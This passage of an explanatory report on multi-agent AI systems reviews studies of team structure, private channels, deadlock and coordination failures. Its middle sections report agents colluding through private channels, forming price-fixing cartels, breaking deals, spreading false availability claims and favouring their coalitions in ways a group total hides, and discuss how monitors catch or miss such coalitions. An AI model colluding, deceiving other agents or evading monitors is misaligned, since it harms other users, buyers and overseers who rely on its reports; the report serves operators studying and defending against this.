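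On the consulting tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues compared a flat team of eleven agents with a hierarchy of twelve, in which a partner delegated through four managers. With Opus 4.1, both scored clearly below a single agent on ethics, and the gaps were smaller for most of the other models. With Opus 4.7 and prompts that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 points below a single agent on the seven-point scale, and the hierarchy scored 0.95 below. But many of the single-agent runs had no score. In the four scenarios with complete data, the order reversed, with the flat team 0.68 points below and the hierarchy 0.51 below. These results don't show a dependable difference between the two structures.

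Shen and colleagues reached a similar result with a more varied sample of 90 consulting teams. The teams had 3 to 16 agents, arranged in hierarchies, in hub-and-spoke groups, in flat groups or at random. Structure had little effect on the gap, though hierarchies and hub-and-spoke groups scored slightly lower on both ethics and business value.

Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic models, so the gap may not extend to other developers' models. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with GPT-4.1, whose single agents also scored low on ethics, or with GPT-5-mini, whose teams often failed to format their emails correctly. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how current non-Claude teams would behave.

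### When each agent serves a different user

The coders shared one assignment, but agents that share a calendar or code repository may each work for a different person, and then no one may have asked any of them to look after the overall outcome. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of this kind with a single coordinator that serves all the users. The table covers teams whose agents could message each other.

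| What the users shared | Measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget for research jobs | Share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Testing machines before a software release | Share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

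In a fourth environment, personal assistants placed a group order or booking for which one user had made a specific request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The token budget produced a pattern much like the one in the intercom experiment. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%, so the number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 82% to 25%, so a team four times the size had less than one extra active agent. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not explain all of the decline.

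In the clinic scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams often missed urgent patients for reasons other than a lack of information. For about 80% of the urgent patients they missed, at least one agent eventually had all the facts. Direct messages didn't necessarily help. On matched runs, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of patients without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Agents in both conditions could read shared patient notes.

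A team lead helped when the group lacked priorities. With the token budget, adding a lead that had no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only advise. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, it beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight. This comparison somewhat favours the lead, because the lead was told not to divide the budget equally, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

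Without clear priorities, a lead could make things worse. In the hardest software-release scenario, adding a lead without guidance cut the value released from 65% to 38% of the best plan's value with Opus 5, and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. Giving every Opus 5 agent the release manager's order of priority, without a lead, raised the figure to 97%, though this result comes from only five runs.

The personal assistants' main problem was unread messages. In runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request 94–99% of the time, but had the message in its context only 47–67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with several remedies. With Opus 5, letting only a lead agent place the order worked about as well as trying again without a remedy (47% of requests honoured compared with 46%). Software that blocked the order until the agent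 had read its messages raised the figure to 73%.

### Setting up the role

The responsible agent doesn't have to be the hub. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead was one of the coders. In their consulting teams, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation raised Opus 4.1's ethics scores above a single agent's. Both leads had a duty that covered the whole result and the authority to act on it. If the work fits in one agent's context, the operator can also avoid the problem by giving all of the work to one agent.

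The agent's instructions should specify what it must do as well as what it is responsible for. An example prompt in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tells the lead to stop delegating once the parts are assembled. The lead must then build the product from a clean state, test it against the requirements and fix any discrepancies itself. An alternative prompt has the lead write the whole solution, so it is familiar with every part. The lead uses other agents only to look for flaws, each from a different angle.

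Naming a lead may make the other agents check even less, so the operator needs evidence that the lead does its job. The log should show whether the lead ran the complete system on real data, what it found and what it changed. Software can enforce part of this, much as it made the personal assistants read their messages. For the release reviewers, one agent could be responsible for building the whole change and running the login test, and the release tool could block the change unless that exact build passed, even with four approvals.

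## Deciding which agents may talk in private

An agent responsible for the whole result can act only on what it hears or tests. If two coders privately settle a conflict between their modules, the safety lead may never learn of it. Private channels can be useful for keeping one user's details away from agents that work for other people, and they reduce how much each agent has to read. But they also let some members of a group coordinate against the rest.

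### What agents need in order to collude

To collude, agents need a way to coordinate, an aim that they share with each other but not with the group, and enough control over the outcome to carry out their plan. The group's structure determines which agents can exchange private messages. It also determines much of their control over the outcome, because some agents hand out resources or approve work that others depend on. The aim usually comes from instructions, incentives or training, although an operator can create one by giving agents separate users or rewards.

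*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which agents discuss their strategy, from tacit collusion, in which they settle on a common strategy just by watching each other's actions. Rival shops, for example, can keep prices high this way. Removing private channels therefore makes explicit collusion harder but may not affect tacit collusion.

### Measuring who gains

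*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on cooperative tasks whose best outcome was known. In one task, each agent acts for a software engineer and either claims one ticket (a small piece of work) or skips its turn. The group gains points for completing tickets, especially urgent ones, and loses points for costly assignments and duplicate claims. Each agent knows only its own skills and availability, so the agents discuss their plans before choosing. The other tasks are scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies through hospitals.

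Because a formula sets the score, the experimenters can calculate how far the group fell short of its best possible result. They can also calculate each agent's regret, which is the reward it missed by not making its best choice, given what everyone else chose. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

Suppose five coding agents divide up tickets, and two of them have a private channel. Each agent in the pair could have gained 1 more point by choosing differently, while the other three could have gained 4, 2 and 3 more. The pair's average regret is therefore 1 and the others' is 3, and the coalition advantage is the difference, 2. If the same pair had an advantage of 0.5 without the channel, the channel raised their advantage by 1.5.

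This measure can miss a pair that takes the best tickets. If duplicate claims are heavily penalized, the other agents have no better choice left, so their regret is low even though their rewards are poor. An operator should compare rewards as well as regrets.

### One public channel, with and without a private one

In the main comparison, the control groups had one channel that every agent could read. The experimenters then added a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without suggesting a use for it. In a further condition, they also told the pair to maximise its joint reward. They tested 19 models. A separate language model scored the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

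| Change after adding the private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Probability of at least that many if each model were a coin toss | 32% | 1% |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models are weak evidence that a private channel alone leads agents to favour each other, since chance would produce at least that many about a third of the time. The significance tests in *COLOSSEUM* support the same conclusion. When agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude, coalition advantage, which measures what they did, rose by an average of 0.31, but the change was not reliable (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The collusion score, which measures what they wrote, rose reliably, by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71).

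Some models may be exceptions. When Nakamura and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 versions of the problem instead of ten, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because the channel's effect on it looked large in the main comparison, so they treat the result as exploratory.

A half-point rise in the collusion score is also hard to interpret. On the simplest version of the scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one pair that had not been told to collude, an agent privately told its partner which ticket it was claiming and suggested that they avoid duplicates. The same message would have been helpful on the public channel. The scoring model agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual rater did, but the raters often disagreed about whether messages were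 manipulative.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because a pair with a private channel can exchange more messages than a pair without one and may coordinate better for that reason alone. A fairer control would give the pair an extra channel that the other agents could read.

### Why talk and action diverged

Some talk that looked collusive was probably ordinary planning, which gives a pair no advantage over the others. Other pairs planned to favour themselves but failed. Pairs running Kimi K2 gained little even when they could choose their tickets first. Better tickets were available, but the agents didn't take them.

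Pairs of agents that were simply told to maximise their joint reward gained a larger advantage than pairs that were urged to deceive and manipulate. A reviewer who reads only the messages could therefore flag the least effective pairs.

An operator can also make the opposite mistake and miss a pair that gains an advantage while its messages look harmless. Across the 19 models, changes in the collusion score and in coalition advantage had a slight negative correlation that was not statistically significant, so an operator needs to check both the messages and the distribution of rewards.

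### Pairs that control what others need

In the hospital task, most agents each ran a department, such as radiology or surgery, and one agent, the provisioner, distributed supplies among the hospitals. Nakamura and colleagues instructed some agents to collude and compared coalitions that included the provisioner with coalitions of departments only. Regret in this test ranges from 0, the best possible result, to 1.

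Coalitions that tried to benefit themselves without visibly harming the group had an average regret of 0.02–0.08 if they included the provisioner and 0.20–0.32 if they were made up of departments. A department can schedule its own patients, but the provisioner can decide whether another department has the supplies to treat anyone. The departments had fewer useful actions available, so they often couldn't carry out what they had agreed.

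Coalitions with the provisioner could favour themselves while the group did about as well as an honest one, with overall regret of 0.04–0.09, so an operator who watched only the group's total would have missed them. When the same coalitions tried to damage the group even if they also did worse themselves, overall regret rose to 0.16–0.30. Monitoring should therefore be strictest for agents that control supplies, budgets, permissions or final approval. In the release group, that is the agent that operates the release tool.

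### How the surrounding network matters

The public links around a private channel affect how easily other agents can check what the coalition tells them. In the meeting task, Nakamura and colleagues instructed some GPT-4.1-mini agents to spread false claims about when participants were free. They compared complete graphs, paths (chains), stars and three kinds of random network.

When all the dishonest agents repeated the same claim about one participant, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of dishonest agents in most of the networks. The group's schedule suffered less than the spread of belief would suggest, because one participant's availability affects only some meetings. When each dishonest agent instead made a claim about a different participant, fewer agents believed the claims but the schedule suffered more.

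Belief in these separate claims often stayed low in complete graphs and stars. Agents in both networks are at most two steps apart, so honest agents could easily check a claim with someone else. In a star, though, that check has to go through the hub, so it presumably fails if the hub is in the coalition.

In the ticket task, complete graphs also had lower regret and were less affected by a private channel than the other networks tested. But topology had no consistent effect once the colluding agents tried to persuade others. With GPT-4.1-mini, one persuasion tactic cut the coalition's average regret from 6.6 to 3.2 in a star, yet raised it from 4.3 to 6.7 in a random network. Each average came from only five versions of the problem, so these results don't support choosing a topology to prevent collusion.

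### Private channels between competitors

Private channels have a clearer effect when agents can gain at each other's expense. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), four agents played a bluffing card game in which the next player may challenge a claim. When two agents had a private channel, they challenged claims 31% of the time, compared with 98% without it, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

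The experiment also helps separate the effect of a shared plan from the effect of a private channel. In another condition, the pair received the same secret hint to protect each other but had no private channel. Zeng and Rudzicz measured how equally the four players scored, with 1 meaning that all had the same score. Equality was 0.74 with neither hint nor channel, 0.69 with the hint alone and 0.60 with both. In a second game, about harvesting a shared orchard, the figures were 0.94, 0.79 and 0.67. A shared plan alone helped the pair, but adding a channel helped more. Both games used small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

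Zeng and Rudzicz also tested whether agents would accept such a channel when they could refuse. Ten of twelve models accepted it every time, even though the offer described it as secret and unfair to the other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. But when the offer didn't mention the unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 58% of the time. The wording also affected newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

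An agent can prevent a private link by refusing it. GPT-4.1 accepted every channel it was offered, but only 30% of its own offers led to a working channel, mostly because it often invited Claude, which tended to refuse. An operator can't count on the group including an agent that will refuse, so the software, not the agents, should decide which private links may exist.

### Sellers that can message each other

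Markets allow a direct test of how communication affects agents because economists can calculate the price competition should produce. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, the sellers could message each other privately. All the sellers ran GPT-4.1, and each condition had ten sessions.

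| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

When sellers could exchange messages, they coordinated more and asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike over time. The trade price rose by less than $3, and the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap. Their total profit was lower on average, apparently because buyers refused many of the higher prices. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade gives roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without. This estimate is crude, but it shows how collusion can leave buyers worse off without making sellers richer.

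The overseer read the sellers' messages and could restrict them severely if it found collusion, and the sellers knew this. Prices fell, but the experiment doesn't show whether the reading, the warning or the restriction was responsible. The overseer made almost no difference when the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with poor profit margins. Monitoring a channel may do little if the agents' instructions encourage what the monitor is supposed to prevent.

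Agents also break the deals they make. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated vending business in which competing agents could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Models also differ in how often they collude. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but it also coordinated more often per email.

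### What talking does for human cartels

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, ran a pricing experiment with 168 students, who acted as firms in groups of two, four, six or eight. The firm with the lowest price served the whole market. In theory, talking shouldn't affect whether a cartel can last. If *n* firms share a profit of *π* each round, and the game continues after each round with probability *δ*, a firm that keeps to the agreement can expect *π*/[*n*(1 − *δ*)] in total. A firm that slightly undercuts the others gets about *π* once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement is therefore more profitable if *n* is at most 1/(1 − *δ*), which is six firms at the experiment's continuation probability of 5/6.

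Chat raised profits at every group size. The gain was greatest in medium-sized groups, probably because pairs could often collude without talking, while the largest groups struggled to collude even with chat. Chat helped the firms agree on one pricing scheme and settle disputes. In a later experiment, though, Andres found that communication raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave.

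Fonseca and Normann also let some four-firm groups chat and then switched the chat off, and those groups kept colluding. AI agents that keep their memory might do the same, because the agreement would still be in their contexts. An operator who closes a private channel partway through a task should consider restarting the agents with clean contexts and checking any notes they saved.

### Collusion without private messages

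Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that seller agents could drift into tacit collusion on high prices even without an explicit channel for exchanging messages. Warnings against collusion often failed to stop it when high prices remained profitable and no market rule prevented them.

How much agents can see of each other's past moves may matter as much as whether they can talk. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports prices ranging from near the monopoly level to the competitive level, depending on how the agents were set up. The competitive set-ups gave agents a summary of past prices and let them see their rivals' prices. This is somewhat surprising, since visible prices also make it easier for a cartel to notice undercutting. Testing how agents behave when they see more or less of the price history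 is safer than assuming that hiding it will help.

High prices alone don't prove that agents are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that the agents may have misread their market. In an enforced cartel, when one seller undercuts the others, they cut their own prices enough to make undercutting unprofitable. An operator can test for this by lowering one seller's price and watching how the others respond. If nobody retaliates, better information about the market may fix the problem, but fixing an enforced cartel requires changing the sellers' incentives or what they can observe.

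Evidence from real markets also suggests that high prices can depend on how rivals respond to each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds to the German petrol study that, where two stations competed, margins rose only after both had adopted pricing software.

Coalitions don't need a leader to do harm, either. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) simulated social networks and online shops in which 100 of 1,000 agents had harmful aims. Coalitions whose members chose their own actions did more harm than those that took orders from a leader, apparently because their behaviour was more varied. The agents ran on small models and were prompted to collude, so the experiment doesn't show how often such coalitions would form. It does suggest that finding and removing a ringleader isn't a sufficient defence.

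### Readable channels and shared records

Having an outside monitor read a pair's private channel is the safeguard with the most direct evidence. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents to collude in the ticket task. A monitor running the same model read their private messages and used the public channel to report any coalition planning. Over 40 paired runs, monitoring cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The pairs still had their extra channel, which suggests that their advantage had come partly from secrecy and not only from the additional messages.

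The monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who would take which tickets, including harmless ones. That is acceptable when agents are supposed to divide the tickets in public, but it would produce many false alarms in a group whose members have good reasons to plan in pairs. The test used agents that had been told to collude, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect subtler cases.

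Checking claims against a shared record protects the other agents even if no one detects the coalition. In the meeting task, Nakamura and colleagues gave every agent a read-only record of the targeted participant's true availability. Acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none, although the dishonest agents sent about as many messages as before. This works for facts that the software can record reliably, such as a calendar entry or a test result, but not for matters of judgement.

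Operators should be careful about training agents on the monitor's reports. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that optimising agents against such a signal gives them an incentive to coordinate in less visible ways. It is safer to use the reports to investigate a group and change its permissions. Operators also have to control shared storage, since agents can use it to communicate, as the supposedly isolated agents did in the 2026 message-board incident.

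Agents can talk in private and still be monitored. Personal assistants, for example, may need to discuss a medical appointment without telling every other user's agent, and a separate monitor can read those messages under strict access rules. Agents working on the same assignment seldom need that privacy, so by default they should have no private channels after they have submitted any sealed answers. In the release group, the agent that wrote the change should have no private link to the agent that operates the release tool. If they need to discuss a failed login test, they can do it where all five reviewers can read the discussion.

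## Letting agents act at the same time or in turn

Having reviewers answer a question simultaneously keeps their first verdicts independent, but agents that act simultaneously can get stuck when they need the same resources, even if they discuss everything openly. Suppose two release reviewers each need both the test server and the test database. If one takes the server while the other takes the database, each waits for what the other holds, and neither test runs.

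### Five philosophers and five forks

Computer scientists usually explain deadlock with the dining philosophers problem, which grew out of an exam question that Edsger Dijkstra set in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, each then waits for the fork on their right, which a neighbour is holding. No one puts down a fork until they have eaten, so they all wait forever.

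A deadlock like this needs four conditions. Only one philosopher can hold a given fork at a time, philosophers keep their first fork while they wait for the second, nobody can take a fork from anyone else, and the philosophers wait for one another in a circle. Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock.

Identical agents are prone to deadlock because they tend to reach for the same side. If five agents each choose the left or right fork first, independently and with equal probability, they all choose the same side 6.25% of the time (1/32 for all left plus 1/32 for all right). If each chooses the left 90% of the time, they all choose the same side 59% of the time, and five copies of a model that always starts on the left do so every time.

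### Fixed order and broken symmetry

One classical solution is to acquire resources in a fixed order. Each fork gets a number from 1 to 5, and every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Anyone holding one fork and waiting for another is therefore waiting for a higher-numbered fork. The philosophers can't all end up waiting for each other in a circle, because the fork numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to the first number.

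The other cure is to break the symmetry between the philosophers. One can reach for the right fork first while the rest reach for the left, or each can wait for a random time before trying. At this table, numbering the forks also breaks the symmetry, because it makes the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 start on the opposite side from everyone else. A fixed order is easier to extend to many resources, but agents have to know in advance which ones they will need.

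A fixed order could require both reviewers to take the server before the database. Ordinary software could also grant a reviewer the server and database together or neither, so that no reviewer holds one while waiting for the other.

### Five models at the table

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had groups of language-model agents play the philosophers. At each of 30 steps, an agent could grab its left fork, grab its right fork, release what it held or wait. An agent that held both forks at the end of a step ate a meal and returned the forks. All five agents in a group ran the same model, and in the main comparison they couldn't send messages. A control group chose its moves at random.

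| Model | Deadlock, acting simultaneously (95% interval) | Deadlock, acting in turn (95% interval) | Meals per step, simultaneous | Meals per step, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11–47%) | 0% (0–16%) | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34–74%) | 60.0% (39–78%) | 0.455 | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48–86%) | 25.0% (11–47%) | 0.437 | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59–88%) | 0% (0–11%) | 0.271 | 0.093 |
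| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74–97%) | 0% (0–11%) | 0.146 | 0.057 |
| Random moves | 13.3% (5–30%) | 0% (0–11%) | 0.303 | 0.048 |

Random play deadlocked less often than any of the models when all five agents acted at once. Random agents rarely all choose the same side, and they sometimes put a fork down for no reason. GPT-5.2 and Claude still produced more meals than random play, despite deadlocking more often.

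Each rate comes from 20 or 30 runs. Gemini clearly did worse than random play, but GPT-5.2's 25% is five out of 20 runs, too few to distinguish it from chance. Most of the differences between models are also too small to support a ranking.

Acting in turn eliminated deadlock for three of the five models and for random play. It didn't reduce deadlock for Claude Opus 4.5, whose groups got stuck in a different way. In the stuck runs, about 36% of Claude's actions were waits, and nearly all the rest were attempts to grab unavailable forks. No agent ever held two forks or released the one it had.

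Hasan and BusiReddyGari use two definitions of deadlock. One is a circular wait, in which every fork is taken and no philosopher holds two. The other is running out of steps before the philosophers have eaten enough. Claude's stuck runs count as deadlocks under the second definition.

The time limit doesn't seem to have been applied evenly. Gemini's turn-taking groups averaged only 1.7 meals in 30 steps, yet their fairness score averaged 0.746. The score is 1 when all five philosophers eat equally often, including when none eats, and it is low when only one or two eat. Those averages imply that nobody ate in at least 40% of Gemini's turn-taking runs, although the published deadlock rate for them is zero. By the same calculation, nobody ate in at least a third of Llama's.

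### What a turn costs and what it should cover

Taking turns cut GPT-5.2's output to about a quarter, from 0.446 meals per step to 0.115. The description of the experiment is inconsistent about whether one agent or all five acted during each turn-taking step. The results for random players suggest that only one did. Random players don't react to each other, so if all five had moved in each step, they should have produced about as many meals in either mode, but their output fell by a factor of six when they took turns.

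If only one agent acted per step, GPT-5.2 groups produced meals more slowly when taking turns but made more per model call, at 0.115 compared with roughly 0.09 when all five agents acted at once. However, each agent had only about six turns in a run, compared with up to 30 moves in the simultaneous groups. The turn-taking groups therefore had fewer chances to deadlock, which may explain some of their advantage.

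Agents that take turns can still deadlock if each turn covers only part of an operation. If each of the five philosophers uses its turn to pick up the fork on its left, after five turns they are in the same circular wait as before. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested newer models over five rounds, with each agent taking one turn per round in shuffled order. Groups of five deadlocked in 10% of runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and with Grok 4.2, 30% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% with GPT-5.4. The experiment counted only circular waits as deadlocks.

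The same experiment shows why an operator should count finished work as well as deadlocks. Groups running Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of runs but never ate a meal. Their average score was still 0.827, close to Claude's 0.866, because most of the points were for avoiding deadlock.

Turns are safer when one turn covers a whole operation. A reviewer could take the server and the database, run the test and release both before the next reviewer starts. This prevents a circular wait but leaves the others idle, so it suits short operations. Reviewers can still read files and write their reports at the same time, because those steps don't need anything another reviewer holds.

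### Talking first, following a rule or adding agents

*DPBench* tested most of its remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often, with the agents acting simultaneously.

| Condition for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Runs | Deadlock (95% interval) | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no messages | 30 | 90.0% (74–97%) | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% (70–95%) | 0.141 |
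| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16%) | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% (1–24%) | 0.532 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90.0% (70–97%) | 0.272 |
| Told to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5.0% (1–24%) | 0.585 |
| Told to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0% (0–16%) | 0.275 |
| Told which side to start on | 20 | 0% (0–16%) | 0.733 |
| Ten agents, standard prompt | 30 | 10.0% (4–26%) | 1.111 |

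Zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, so these results don't show that any remedy eliminates deadlock. But the fall from 90% to zero is far too large to be chance.

One round of messages probably fails because the agents announce their plans before hearing anyone else's. If all five announce that they will take the left fork, they learn about the conflict but cannot settle who will change. Further rounds let some agents revise their plans and the others confirm. The single-round prompt also asked for the message and the action in the same reply, so neighbours may have read each message only after they had acted.

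Talking also has drawbacks. Three rounds of messages used four to five times as many model calls per run as one round, and agents carried out their stated plans only 76% of the time. Groups of Llama agents deadlocked in 93% of runs with one round of messages and 77% with none. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that a single round helps.

Adding a rule to the prompt required no extra model calls. The most productive rule told even-numbered agents to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take their left fork first. Hasan and BusiReddyGari call this resource ordering, although it sets which side each agent reaches for first rather than numbering the forks. Their "symmetry-breaking" prompt told agents to wait sometimes, which prevented deadlock but produced fewer than half as many meals.

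A prompt cannot guarantee that agents follow such a rule. In Cursor's coding system, agents forgot to release locks or failed while holding them, and no rule about the order of taking locks would prevent that. The software that manages the locks should enforce the order and take back any lock held past a time limit.

The fall in deadlock with ten agents shows that Gemini's agents did not share a perfectly fixed habit, since ten agents with the same habit would deadlock as reliably as five. A rough model can explain the change. If five agents have a 7.4% chance of forming a circle at each step, they have a 90% chance of forming one within 30 steps. For ten agents to form a circle, two such groups must do so at the same step, which has a probability of 0.074², or about 0.5%. Over 30 steps, that gives a 15% chance, which is within the measured interval. Adding agents still isn't a practical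 cure, because in most real groups the extra agents would compete for the same server instead of adding more forks.

### Identical agents with identical evidence

Deadlock is one result of a more general problem, which is that agents given the same information make the same choice when the group needs them to make different ones. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied this problem in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, using simulated computing services. Sixteen agents each had one job to submit to service A or service B before a deadline. Service B could process two jobs per round. Service A was down at first, then recovered and could process six per round, but every agent read the same status report, which was two rounds out of date.

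The agents abandoned A when they weren't told it might recover. In one test, 12 agents had to choose a service just after A had recovered, while the report still showed it as down. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,152 such decisions and never chose A. Adding 69 words on how A could recover and a more detailed report raised the share that tried A to 58% for Luna and 99% for Haiku.

With four of the five models, agents sent nearly all their requests to service A once they had evidence that it was working. In the main test, nine agents each had one decision left, which they made without seeing the others' choices. All nine had received a record showing that a request to A had just succeeded. Seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs, but nine requests to A complete only six and leave B idle. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent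 between 212 and 216 of each model's 216 requests to A, and their groups completed about six jobs each. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 147 of their 216 requests to B, the smaller service, and their groups completed an average of 4.9 jobs.

Each agent's choice of A was reasonable on its own, since A was working and had the larger capacity. But if the other eight agents all chose A, the ninth would have a two-in-three chance of succeeding there and would be certain to succeed at B. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not reliably spread their requests between A and B.

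Identical agents given identical input have the same probability of making each choice, but they can still choose differently. The group's result depends on how strongly those probabilities favor one option. If each of the nine agents independently chose A 74% of the time, the group would complete 7.4 jobs on average, the most that agents choosing independently with a shared probability can achieve. The Sol and Haiku agents chose A every time. Gemini's agents varied in their choices, but their average split between the options was poor.

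When agents can try again, they may all choose the same service at once. In a version without an outage, 16 Luna agents saw how many requests each service had received in the previous round. All 16 went to A, the ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight that B rejected returned to A. When the software hid those counts, the group finished its jobs sooner.

Prompting agents to consider what others will do can also worsen their coordination. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads each day. When the agents received only a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. Adding a warning that other drivers would probably follow the same tip raised the average to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the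 agents avoided the recommended road. Any agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey to 26 minutes if it alone had switched, but hardly any switched, even after 100 days. Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed almost evenly split between the roads.

Predicting what others will do had nearly eliminated deadlock among Gemini's philosophers. The results may differ because one philosopher who holds back is enough to prevent deadlock, while balancing two roads requires half of the agents to choose differently from the other half.

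### Giving each agent something different

The study of computing services also tested making agents differ by giving each one a random number without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, while in another, each received a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers, each given to nine agents, so only the way the numbers were grouped changed. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

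| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent about the same share of requests to A whether the agents in each group shared a number (160 of 216) or had different ones (158). But nine of 24 groups completed all eight jobs with different numbers, and none did with a shared one. This is strong evidence that the identical input caused the loss, at least for Sol and Gemini. Luna and Haiku mostly did not use the numbers.

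Some models that had ignored the number did better when the prompt included a rule for using it. The rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed an average of 7.46 jobs. The average was below eight because the number of agents that drew below 0.22 varied between groups. An ordinary scheduler that can see all the jobs could assign exactly two to B.

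The numbers also have to be random. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari asked agents in groups of four to decide separately whether to participate, with a target of one third participating. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat an identifier in the prompt as a number and to participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When all four agents saw the same identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with roughly 20% expected from independent choices.

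Giving agents different identifiers also failed when the software had created the identifiers in the same millisecond. These identifiers begin with the time, so they shared their leading digits, and about 94% of the agents took part. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly, since 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous when they shared an identifier. An operator who wants agents to spread out should therefore give each one a fresh random number or, better, a specific assignment, rather than rely on task numbers, timestamps or requests to be random.

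Crowding onto one service doesn't always cause agents to lose work. When Luna and Haiku had only six jobs left, or a second round to try again, they lost none even when every agent chose A. Operators need to separate agents' choices mainly when demand exceeds what one service can handle before the deadline.

### Groups that talk but never settle

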